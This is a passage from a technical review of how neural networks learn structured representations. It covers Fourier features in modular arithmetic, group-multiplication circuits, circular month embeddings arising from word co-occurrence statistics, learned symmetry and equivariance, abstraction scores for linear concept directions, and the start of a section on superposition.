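- weight vectors of fixed length and a small, fixed output scale;
- a simplified loss that is accurate while all scores are near zero.

He and colleagues prove that training on the simplified loss stays close to training on the real one for any fixed length of time if the output scale is small enough, but convergence takes unlimited time. In a second stage, they freeze the directions and train only the output scale. The loss then goes to zero if every right answer already has the highest score. They prove this condition for a class of groups in which the order of combining elements does not matter, and they observed it in a 21-element group in which the order does matter.

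Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that such assumptions matter. The counterexample is a single ReLU neuron trained on the full addition table without weight decay. The neuron is initially active for only one pair of numbers, and its outgoing weights favor the wrong answers. Gradient flow lowers its activation until it switches off permanently. Its weights are then equal except for one entry, so all nonzero frequencies are equally strong. With $p=7$, each of the three frequencies has a third of the strength.

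With random starting weights, a ReLU neuron has a positive probability of ending up dead, so no theorem can guarantee that every ReLU neuron will settle on one frequency. A dead neuron does no harm in a large network, and a single neuron cannot solve the task anyway.

### Clocks and pizzas

Even if two networks use the same waves, they may combine them differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that transformers learn two distinct algorithms for modular addition, depending on their attention. With trainable attention, the "clock" multiplies coordinates to get $(\cos\omega(a+b),\sin\omega(a+b))$, a point on the circle. With uniform attention, the "pizza" simply adds the two points:

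$$(\cos\omega a+\cos\omega b,\;\sin\omega a+\sin\omega b)$$

The result lies inside a disc, at a distance of $2\,|\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)|$ from the center, so the answer is hard to read when the two points are nearly opposite each other.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that these are different algorithms. They took all the neurons that share a frequency and examined their weighted input sums, before the activation function. In one clock network and one pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in these sums, and the points formed the same disc. They found similar results in hundreds of networks they trained themselves with $p=59$.

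Their explanation starts from the form of a typical first-layer neuron:

$$\cos(\omega a+\varphi_L)+\cos(\omega b+\varphi_R)$$

The points form a disc if the two phases are equal in every neuron, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions if the phases are independent. A network that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of their sum, learned the torus.

The evidence that the two kinds of attention lead to nearly the same solution is strong because the shapes in later layers also match. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and include the torus in the same family, since flattening it gives the disc. This similarity is looser, because flattening merges points that are separate on the torus.

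*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of network at a more abstract level. With $p=59$, a wave of frequency 15 repeats about every four numbers, so neurons with this frequency narrow the answer down to candidates about four apart. Neurons with other frequencies give candidates with other spacings, and only one candidate fits them all. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine its remainder after division by 15.

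### Representations or cosets?

A similar dispute arose over permutations. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group called $S_5$. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that a network trained to combine these permutations had memorized their matrices in two irreducible representations and used these matrices to find the answer.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and explained it differently. They noticed that the weighted input to a neuron takes only a few distinct values, and that each value corresponds to a coset. A coset is the set formed by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element. For example, the permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, and its cosets include the five sets of 24 permutations that send object 1 to the same position.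 On their account, the network works out which cosets contain the answer.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure missing from both accounts. Some irreducible representations permute a finite set of vectors, and the neurons' weights are built from such sets. For example, the 2 × 2 matrices of the triangle's group permute three vectors of length 1 that point to the corners, one of which is (1, 0). Suppose a neuron's weight for each group element is the inner product of (0.8, 0.6) with the corner to which that element moves (1, 0). The six elements then give only three values, 0.80, 0.12 and −0.92, each shared by two elements. The weights come from one irreducible representation and are also constant on cosets, so both descriptions of the neuron are correct.

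For $S_5$, a typical set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors. The neuron is inactive if the two permutations being combined bring its vectors to the same place. When it is active, it lowers the score of any answer that would require the vectors to coincide, so the correct answer is never penalized.

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that computes a guaranteed lower bound on a network's accuracy. For 45% of their $S_5$ networks, the bound was at least 95%, and the program ran three times faster than checking every input. For the other 55%, the bound was below 95%. They could not get a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations alone.

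### What the symmetry leaves open

The symmetry of a task determines its irreducible representations, and so which Fourier features a network can use. The starting weights, architecture and training determine which of these it learns and how it combines them. For example, adding the embeddings of the two inputs leads to a disc-shaped representation, while concatenating them leads to a torus.

Neurons can learn representations other than those the training objective seems to favor. In the theory of He and colleagues, a neuron can reach a higher value of $E$ with a small representation than with a large one. But when they trained networks on permutations of four objects, neurons learned the larger representations more often. A representation made of $d\times d$ matrices accounts for $d^2$ of the 24 dimensions of a weight vector. On average, each of the two 3 × 3 representations therefore starts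 with 9/24 of a random vector's squared length and each of the two one-dimensional ones with 1/24, a difference that training amplifies.

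## How does symmetry in ordinary data shape a representation?

Ordinary text is at best roughly symmetric, unlike modular addition, which is exactly symmetric by definition. Language models still arrange the months of the year in a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this circle to how often pairs of words occur near each other. The question is harder for images, because a network often sees an object in only a few of its possible positions.

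### From word counts to geometry

Karkada and colleagues start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which are far simpler than language models. These models give each word a fixed list of numbers, its embedding, and learn only from which words occur close together. Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together in a short stretch of text. The theory uses the normalized excess over chance:

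$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

This is 0 for unrelated words and about 0.67 for words that occur together twice as often as chance predicts.

Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that training word2vec comes close to minimizing $\lVert WW^\top-M^\star\rVert^2$, where $W$ has one row per word. The embeddings' similarity matrix $WW^\top$ therefore approximates $M^\star$ as closely as the number of dimensions $d$ allows. An eigenvector of $M^\star$ is a list of numbers that the matrix only multiplies by a factor, its eigenvalue. The best approximation keeps the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each one with a positive eigenvalue $\lambda$ supplies one coordinate of the embeddings, equal to $\sqrt\lambda\,\phi_i$ for word $i$, where $\phi$ is the eigenvector.

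In practice, word2vec also trains a second matrix $W'$ for the surrounding words and fits the product $WW'^\top$. This brings back the invertible-matrix symmetry of linear layers, which could stretch a circle into an ellipse. Karkada and colleagues prevent this stretching by starting the two matrices as rotated copies of each other. The conservation law of gradient flow then keeps them balanced. So even here, the geometry depends on the starting weights as well as the statistics of the text.

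### Why the months form a circle

Suppose that $M^\star$ depends only on the interval between two months, so that January and March have the same entry as June and August. Each row of the months' table is then the row above it, shifted by one place. Such a matrix is called circulant. Here is a made-up example for winter, spring, summer and autumn:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4&0.1&0.4\\0.4&1&0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.4&1&0.4\\0.4&0.1&0.4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

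Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, −1) gives 0.9 times the same list, so both are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.9. Together they put winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67), evenly spaced on a circle. The eigenvector (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.3 and adds a third dimension. It raises winter and summer by 0.27 and lowers spring and autumn by 0.27, which bends the circle into a saddle. The remaining eigenvector, (1, 1, 1, 1), only shifts all four points by the same amount.

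The same thing happens with any number of evenly spaced words on a cycle. If $C(r)$ is the entry for two words at a distance $r$, then

$$\sum_jC(x_i-x_j)\cos(kx_j)=\lambda_k\cos(kx_i),\qquad\lambda_k=\sum_rC(r)\cos(kr)$$

for every wave that fits into the cycle a whole number of times. The matching sine has the same eigenvalue, so each frequency contributes a circle with a radius proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$.

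Symmetry produces the waves, but the shape of $C$ determines which of them dominate. In Wikipedia, $C$ falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. Measure time so that a year has length 2, and let $\sigma$ be the distance over which $C$ falls by a factor of $e$ (before adding the contributions from neighboring years). For many evenly spaced words, the wave with $n$ cycles per year has the amplitude

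$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\pi^2n^2\sigma^2}}$$

With $\sigma=1$, the variances $a_n^2$ of the first three waves are 0.184, 0.049 and 0.022. The first wave has 3.7 times the variance of the second, or about 3.5 times with the exact formula for twelve months. A plot of the two strongest directions shows a clean circle. With $\sigma=0.1$, the ratio would be only 1.3, so the circle would hardly stand out, although the symmetry would be just as exact.

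### Years and places

Years do not wrap around, so the waves no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for an exponential $C$ and a dense sequence of years. With $\sigma=1$ and a total length of 2, the three strongest components complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles over the full range of years. Together, the first two form an open horseshoe, and the faster ones add the ripples that other researchers had seen in language models.

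This also explains why a weighted sum of the activations can recover a date. The slowest component rises almost steadily with time. For $\sigma=1$, a linear function of it accounts for about 95% of the variance in the date, and the faster components correct the remaining error. For cycles and their higher-dimensional versions, Karkada and colleagues proved that the squared error falls at least as fast as $1/r$ when the probe uses $r$ components, or $1/\sqrt r$ for positions on a map. Probes trained on the embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020 followed the predicted rate. A probe can therefore read the date from a model that doesn't store it as a separate quantity.

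### Tests on Wikipedia and language models

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. The entries for pairs of months depended mainly on the interval between them and fitted the exponential formula, except where a month was paired with itself. This exception doesn't affect the result, because adding the same number along the diagonal raises all eigenvalues equally. The embeddings of months, years and all 365 calendar dates followed the predicted curves.

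They then recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters, at the end of short prompts that named a month, a year or a US state. The activations for months formed a circle, and those for years formed an open, rippled curve. For the states, the theory assumes that how often two names occur together depends on the distance between the states, and it predicts slow waves across the map. These waves appeared in the word embeddings, in a separate text embedding model and in Gemma.

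The theory predicted the frequencies and relative strengths of the waves well, but usually not their absolute size. One reason is that it assumes $M^\star$ has no negative eigenvalues, whereas the real matrix has about as many negative as positive ones. $\sigma$ is also fitted to the counts.

Some of the deviations have clear causes. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has unusually many articles about them. The word "May" lies off the circle because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when computing the main directions of the word embeddings. Gemma processes years digit by digit, which makes its representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 more similar than the theory predicts.

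### A circle without the pairs that should produce it

The months still form a circle in the right order even when the data on pairs of months is removed. Karkada and colleagues simulated the removal of every sentence that mentions two months by setting all 144 entries for pairs of months to zero, then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The similarity matrix for the months closely matched the deleted entries.

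The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. To model this, let the time of year $t$ be a latent variable, one that the text never states but that influences which words appear. A word $i$ with its peak at $t_i$ has the probability

$$P(i\mid t)=P_i\,[1+g(t-t_i)]$$

where $g$ is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

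$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,[1+K(t_i-t_j)]$$

where $K(\Delta)$ is the average of $g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)$. The translation symmetry is now a consequence of the model, and it covers all $N$ seasonal words instead of only the months.

The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to $N$, while the deleted block stays 12 by 12. With enough seasonal words, the deletion barely changes the strongest eigenvectors. A model with few dimensions keeps only these eigenvectors, so it fills in the deleted entries using the rest of the table, whereas one with enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table would also reproduce the zeros.

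Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months in a much smaller table. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no connection to the seasons, did not restore it. This is good evidence for the latent-variable account, because it suggests that the order came back because the seasonal words carry information about the time of year, not just because the model had more words.

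### What pairwise counts leave out

A word embedding is the same in every sentence, but a transformer adjusts a word's representation to its context. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the names of the months alone, "May" stayed out of place in every layer. When "The month of the year is" came first, "May" moved toward the circle of months over successive layers. Pairwise counts cannot describe this change because it depends on several words at once.

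The counts also ignore which of two words comes first. They contain the distance between February and March but not the direction, which a model needs to find the month five months after November. The theory also doesn't explain how training a transformer produces the same geometry as word2vec. Karkada and colleagues altered the counts only for word embeddings and did not retrain a language model on altered text, so the evidence for Gemma is a match between shapes. They cite other research in which language models learn simple correlations before complex ones, which would make pairwise counts a plausible foundation for the later layers.

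### Rotations a network has only partly seen

A representation is invariant under a transformation if it stays the same when we transform the input, and equivariant if it changes in a corresponding way. The sum-based XOR network's hidden layer is invariant under swapping the inputs, and the difference-based network's is equivariant.

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, asked whether a network can learn such a symmetry from some classes and apply it to another. They trained networks on handwritten digits in eight orientations but left out the upright orientation of one digit. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did well on new images of the kinds they had seen, but much worse on the missing orientation. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, so there was no delayed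 improvement as in grokking.

Their theory treats the networks as lazy, with the neural tangent kernel as a fixed table of similarities between images. Take one image from each of two classes, with labels +1 and −1, and rotate both in equal steps. If we list the copies alternately and the table is circulant, the error on one missing copy is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1/\lambda_{\text{alt}}}{\text{average of }1/\lambda\text{ over all frequencies}}$$

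Here $\lambda_{\text{alt}}$ is the eigenvalue of the alternating wave (+1, −1, +1, …), which is the pattern of the labels.

The matrix for the seasons can serve as an example. Let its rows stand for an upright 4, an upright 6, an upside-down 4 and an upside-down 6, and suppose the upright 4 is missing from the training set. The right answer is +1:

| Similarity to the upside-down 4 | Similarity to each 6 | Error | Prediction |
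|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.19 | −1.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the network mistakes the 4 for a 6 because it looks more like a 6. In the second, the classes are further apart and the sign is right. The network in the last row is invariant by design and cannot tell the two orientations apart.

Perin and Deny conclude that a network without built-in invariance correctly classifies a missing orientation if the classes are far enough apart in its kernel, or if the rotated copies are spaced so closely that the missing one has near neighbors of its own class. In both cases the network relies on local resemblance and has not learned the symmetry. As the theory predicts, accuracy on the missing orientation rose gradually with the number of angles.

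Building a symmetry into a network helps reliably only if it matches the symmetry in the data. A convolutional network that averages over all positions in its last layer is exactly invariant under translations. Its errors on rotated digits were small, but the theory gives no guarantee for rotations. Without the averaging step, the theory gives no guarantee even for translations.

Real pairs of digits do not give a circulant table, so Perin and Deny made it circulant by averaging along the diagonals. The errors calculated from the averaged table still agreed well with those of most of the networks they tested, including ordinary trained ones. However, a theory of fixed kernels cannot establish their broader conclusion that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries. They acknowledge that networks in the rich regime might behave differently.

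There is some evidence that networks can learn symmetries from their training data. Networks that have seen part of an addition table can learn its shift symmetry and complete the rest. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) describes a deep network trained with weight decay to predict a high-dimensional motion with rotation symmetry. Its hidden layer kept only two dimensions, which summarized what the rotations leave unchanged. The proposed reason is that such training favors functions that pass through few dimensions, and a network needs fewer dimensions if it discards what the rotations change. If this preference is too strong, the network can also ignore differences that matter.

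### Showing the network transformed copies

The usual remedy is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for a small transformer that classifies three-dimensional shapes given as sets of points. The transformer learned translations, rotations and changes of scale from few copies. Combinations of these were harder to learn, and transformations that change angles, such as shearing, were hardest. When training included only small transformations of the three basic kinds, the learned invariance extended to larger ones, though less well for translations than for changes of scale.

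The order makes sense given what attention can compute easily. Before the softmax, the attention score between points $x_i$ and $x_j$ is proportional to $x_i^\top Bx_j$, with $B=W_QW_K^\top$. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity, the score is proportional to an inner product, which rotations do not change. In a transformer trained with 16 rotated copies of each shape, rotating a shape hardly changed the attention pattern.

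For translations, the attention in the first layer often concentrated on a single landmark point, and its output tended to point against the original coordinates. This fits a simple way to remove a shift $s$, which is to subtract the landmark $x_1$:

$$(x_i+s)-(x_1+s)=x_i-x_1$$

The normalization layers are mainly responsible for how the network handles changes of scale. Santos-Escriche and colleagues confirmed in simplified models that these components are sufficient, but they did not intervene on the mechanisms in the full transformer.

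Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, studied the average output of many networks with different random starts. They proved that this average is exactly equivariant if the networks are infinitely wide and the training set contains every transformed copy of each example. The result holds throughout training and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data, but it is not guaranteed for a single network.

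*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to networks of finite width and to SGD with random augmentation, and shows why it holds. Transforming a network's input has the same effect as transforming its weights, apart from a matching transformation of the output. If the random initialization makes a set of weights and its transformed version equally likely, training on symmetric data keeps them equally likely, and the asymmetries of individual networks cancel in the ensemble average. The architecture must also allow the transformed weights. For example, 90° rotations require convolution filters that keep their shape when rotated by 90°.

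This is a statistical version of the guarantee that Zhao and colleagues reported for symmetric initial weights. It requires the distribution of starting weights to be symmetric, rather than the weights of each individual network.

Gerken and Kessel tested the effect on networks that predict the energy of a small grid of magnets. When inputs unlike the training data were rotated, the predictions of single networks varied by about 82% of a typical energy, while the average prediction of a large ensemble of wide networks varied by about 0.8%. They also trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing in 16 orientations and tested them on handwritten digits. An ensemble of 100 networks gave the same answer for 15.2 of the 16 orientations on average, compared with 12.8 for single networks.

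These results concern the averaged output and give little information about hidden layers. The average is equivariant even before training.

### Symmetric outputs with asymmetric hidden layers

A single network can also have a symmetric output without a symmetric hidden layer. For inputs between −1 and 1, these two networks both compute $|x|$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)+1$$

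The inputs 0.5 and −0.5 give the hidden activations (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) in the first network, so changing the sign of the input swaps the two neurons' activations. In the second network they give (0.5, 1.5) and (0, 0.5), so changing the sign does more than swap the activations.

*Low-Rank Networks Recover Weight and Functional Symmetry Better*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, reports both outcomes in networks built from random features. Networks with a low-rank bottleneck could recover a symmetric function even though training used one example at a time, without adding its mirror image. When they did, the internal parts of the function were symmetric too, and the first layer contained mirrored pairs of neurons with matching outgoing weights, as in the first formula for $|x|$. Other networks reached a low loss and a nearly symmetric output, but their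 internal parts stayed asymmetric. The evidence comes from sums of cosines and some multidimensional tasks, so it does not show whether a low-rank bottleneck would help with the missing orientations in Perin and Deny's images.

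## How do concepts become directions in activation space?

In many word embeddings, the step from "woman" to "man" is roughly parallel to the step from "queen" to "king". The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this observation to say that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so changing the concept moves the activations in the same direction whatever else the input contains. Much practical work depends on this hypothesis. A linear probe detects a concept by taking a weighted sum of the activations, and steering adds a concept's direction to the activations to change a network's behavior.

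Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can select a feature in a single step if that feature lies along a direction. This advantage does not explain how training produces such directions or how close to parallel they become.

### The abstraction score

Suppose a network sees red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Subtracting the mean activation vector of the red circles from that of the red squares gives the shape direction among red objects, $u_{\text{red}}$. The blue objects give $u_{\text{blue}}$. The abstraction score for shape is the cosine similarity between the two:

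$$\alpha=\frac{u_{\text{red}}\cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\lVert u_{\text{red}}\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that shape has the same direction in both colors, and −1 means that the direction reverses. To see what lowers the score, let $s=\pm1$ stand for square or circle and $c=\pm1$ for red or blue. We can always write the four class means as

$$\mu_{s,c}=\mu_0+s\,\mu_S+c\,\mu_C+sc\,\mu_{SC}$$

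The vector $\mu_S$ is the part of the shape direction that both colors share. The last term is the interaction, which encodes the XOR of shape and color. The two shape directions are $2(\mu_S+\mu_{SC})$ and $2(\mu_S-\mu_{SC})$. If $\mu_S$ and $\mu_{SC}$ are perpendicular, the score is

$$\alpha=\frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu},\qquad\nu=\frac{\lVert\mu_{SC}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu_S\rVert^2}$$

For example, if the four means are the points $(s,c,sc)$, they form a tetrahedron with $\nu=1$ and $\alpha=0$. The first coordinate still separates all squares from all circles, so a probe trained on both colors works. A probe that uses only the red direction, (2, 0, 2), gives the same value for blue squares and blue circles.

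Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive how the score affects such a probe. If the probe's values for blue objects are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ within each class, its error is about

$$P_{\text{error}}\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert=4\sigma$, this gives:

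| Abstraction score | Error on the new color |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 12% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 84% |

The formula assumes that the probe's threshold lies halfway between the two blue class means, but someone who knows only the red objects cannot place it there. A badly placed threshold causes further errors.

### Two arguments for perfect alignment

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, trace parallel directions to gradient descent. In their model of next-word prediction, each word is a combination of yes-or-no concepts. The probability of a word depends on the inner product of its vector with a vector for the context. Consider pairs of words that differ only in gender, such as "king" and "queen", and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two vectors of a pair. If one context $f_1$ requires a male word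 and another context $f_0$ a female one, the relevant part of the loss is

$$e^{-\Delta\cdot f_1}+e^{\Delta\cdot f_0}$$

This has the same form for every pair. If some direction separates the two contexts, lengthening $\Delta$ along it always lowers the loss, so $\Delta$ keeps growing. The random starting value becomes negligible, and every pair's difference turns toward the same direction. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between the differences approaches 1 as training time goes to infinity. However, their proof assumes the context vectors are fixed and covers only this part of the training problem.

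Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, study the optimal solutions rather than how training reaches them. They consider networks with one hidden layer and weight decay, where the targets are the concept labels and every combination of labels has equally many examples. For ReLU networks, they prove that the hidden layer is abstract at every global minimum. They extend this result to two broad families of activation functions and to deeper networks.

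A linear network with whitened inputs shows why this is plausible. When its weight norm is as small as possible, its hidden layer contains only the modes of the function it computes. Separate labels for shape and color have no interaction mode, so the hidden layer has none either. The argument depends on the weight penalty, because the network could also answer perfectly with the tetrahedron.

Trained networks usually fall short of a perfect score. When Yang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on rendered images of red and blue cubes and spheres, the score did not rise steadily, and it leveled off well below 1.

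### A solvable model of the score

To explain such trajectories, Yang and colleagues use a linear network with hidden activations $Z=WX$ and output weights $W_r$. It minimizes

$$\frac12\lVert W_rZ-Y\rVert^2+\frac1{2\gamma}\lVert W_r\rVert^2$$

where the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and targets. The exact solution rests on two assumptions:

- **Fast output weights.** At every moment, $W_r$ is the best choice for the current hidden layer, as if it learned much faster than $W$.
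- **Two-factor symmetry.** The similarity matrices of the inputs, the targets and the initial hidden layer do not change if we swap examples within a class, exchange squares and circles throughout, or exchange red and blue throughout.

The second assumption is a data symmetry, and it makes the problem solvable. All the similarity matrices then share the same modes, which are the overall mean, shape, color, the interaction and the variation within classes. As in the exact solution for linear networks by Saxe and colleagues, each mode evolves on its own. If a mode has strength $x_m$ in the inputs and $y_m$ in the targets, its strength $\lambda_m$ in the hidden layer follows

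$$\frac{d\lambda_m}{dt}=\frac{2\gamma\,x_my_m\,\lambda_m}{(1+\gamma\lambda_m)^2}$$

Only the shape mode and the interaction mode affect the score for shape. Yang and colleagues call the shape mode the signal and the interaction mode the noise. Let $\nu_x$ be the strength of the interaction mode divided by that of the shape mode in the inputs, and $\nu_y$ the same ratio in the targets.

While a mode is small, it grows exponentially at the rate $2\gamma x_my_m$. Once it is large, the denominator slows it down, and its strength approaches $2\sqrt{x_my_mt/\gamma}$. (It never stops growing, because only the output weights carry a penalty and larger activations allow smaller output weights.) The ratio of the two modes therefore approaches the square root of $\nu_x\nu_y$, which gives the terminal law:

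$$\alpha_\infty=\frac{1-r}{1+r},\qquad r=\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$$

If $\nu_x=\nu_y=0.25$, then $r=0.25$ and the final score is 0.6. If $\nu_y=0$, the final score is 1 even if the inputs interact strongly. Separate labels for shape and color give $\nu_y=0$, so the law is consistent with Wang and colleagues' result. In next-word prediction, the targets are samples from a distribution, and their interaction mode is not necessarily negligible.

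### Why the score can rise and then fall

If $\nu_x\nu_y<1$, the shape mode has the higher exponential growth rate, so at first it becomes much larger than the interaction and the score approaches 1. The shape mode then slows down while the interaction is still growing exponentially, and the score falls toward its terminal value.

The following scores come from the exact solution with $\nu_x=\nu_y=0.25$ and a hidden layer that starts with the same ratio. A unit of time is the time in which a small shape mode grows by a factor of $e$, and the starting strength is the initial value of $\gamma\lambda_S$, where $\lambda_S$ is the strength of the shape mode:

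| Time | Starting strength 0.001 | Starting strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The starting scale therefore strongly affects the highest score a network reaches, but not its final score. Yang and colleagues prove that, for networks whose score starts below its final value, the maximum approaches 1 as the initial weights shrink (the rich limit). In the lazy limit of large weights, the score never rises noticeably above its final value. The time a network's score stays close to 1 grows with the logarithm of the inverse starting strength. A researcher who stopped training during this period would find an almost perfectly linear concept, although longer training would make it less linear.

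The early peak is also the part of the theory that depends most on the assumption of fast output weights. When Yang and colleagues compared their simplified training with ordinary gradient descent in a small simulation, the scores differed early in training, when the simplified version peaked, and became similar later. They conclude that the assumption is a useful approximation for the later stages but not for the start.

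### The effect of depth

In a linear network with $L$ hidden layers that stay balanced, the ratio of the interaction to the shape mode in the last hidden layer approaches

$$\nu_x^{1/(L+1)}\,\nu_y^{L/(L+1)}$$

Deeper networks therefore follow the targets more closely. With $\nu_x=1$ and $\nu_y=1/16$, the final score is 0.60 with one hidden layer, 0.78 with three, and close to 0.88 with very many. If the inputs are more abstract than the targets, however, additional layers lower the score. Within a network, the score changes gradually from the inputs' score in the early layers to its final value in the last layer.

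Yang and colleagues tested these predictions on small ResNets with ReLU, using the images of cubes and spheres and 20 random starts per setting. The maximum score fell as the initial weights grew. The final score rose as the number of blocks increased from two to eight, and in the deepest networks the score also rose from layer to layer. For each of two concepts, they also found that the score was about 0.68 higher in a later area of macaque visual cortex than in an earlier one. These results match the direction of the predicted effects but do not test the exact formulas.

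### What activation functions do to a concept

An activation function can undo the alignment that the weights have produced. Take four neurons with the weighted sums $s+c$, $s-c$, $-s+c$ and $-s-c$. These contain no interaction, so their abstraction score is 1. After ReLU, each of the four classes activates a different neuron:

| Class | Weighted sums | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 0, 0, −2) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
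| Blue square | (0, 2, −2, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, −2, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−2, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |

The shape directions are now (2, 0, −2, 0) and (0, 2, 0, −2), which are perpendicular, and the score is 0.

Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this attenuation for infinitely wide layers. The score of the activations equals the score of the weighted sums times a factor between 0 and 1. The result holds for ReLU, leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor $\omega$ instead of setting them to zero) and the error function erf, which is S-shaped and similar to tanh.

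This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' proof that ReLU networks are abstract at their global minima, because neurons can keep a score of 1 by specializing in shape or color. The neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(c)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-c)$ are one example. The theory of attenuation instead assumes that the weighted sums are Gaussian across neurons, so almost every neuron responds to a mixture of shape and color.

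The two kinds of activation function also lead to different end points. With erf, the terminal score of the weighted sums stays close to the linear law. With ReLU, it depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Suppose the targets contain no interaction, which guarantees a score of 1 in a linear network. In a ReLU network with equally strong shape and color modes, the weighted sums reach 1 only if $\nu_x\le1$, and their score approaches −1 as the interaction in the inputs becomes dominant. Leaky ReLU is more tolerant, with a threshold of

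$$1+\frac{4\omega}{(1-\omega)^2}$$

which is 9 for $\omega=0.5$. Earlier experiments had found that tanh networks often have more abstract representations than ReLU networks, and this offers an explanation.

### Tests on DINOv3 and Gemma 4

If activation functions weaken concept directions, removing one should strengthen them. Yang and colleagues tested this on two pretrained transformers. They replaced only the activation function in the feed-forward part of one block with a linear function, then measured the activations immediately after that block.

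The first model was DINOv3, an image model with 24 blocks. The change raised or preserved the shape score at every layer on 4,000 images of cubes and spheres. In the unmodified model, the score improved from layer to layer, as the theory of depth predicts.

The second was Gemma 4 E2B, a Google language model with 35 blocks. The concepts were 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. The score was the average cosine similarity between the difference vectors of all pairs, and the researchers changed only the last block:

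| | Original | Linear last block |
|---|---|---|
| Average abstraction score | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Average probe accuracy on unseen word pairs | 94.4% | 95.3% |

The score rose for all 18 concepts. Probe accuracy rose or stayed the same for 17 of them and fell from 85.0% to 83.8% for the other, French to Spanish.

A probe can be this accurate despite a score of only 0.2 between individual pairs because it combines many pairs. If the word-specific parts of the differences are unrelated, the average of 40 differences has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the direction they share.

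The consistency across concepts is good evidence that the activation function in this block makes the directions less parallel, but the effect on probes is small. Yang and colleagues report no comparison with other similarly sized changes to the block, so the attenuation law may not be the only explanation.

### More concepts than dimensions

A language model has to represent far more features than it has neurons in a layer, and a space with $m$ dimensions has only $m$ perpendicular directions. But the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $m$. Superposition means using these overlapping directions to represent more features than there are dimensions.

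Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a small network that has to compress a list of features and restore it. Each feature $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

$$h=Wx,\qquad\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

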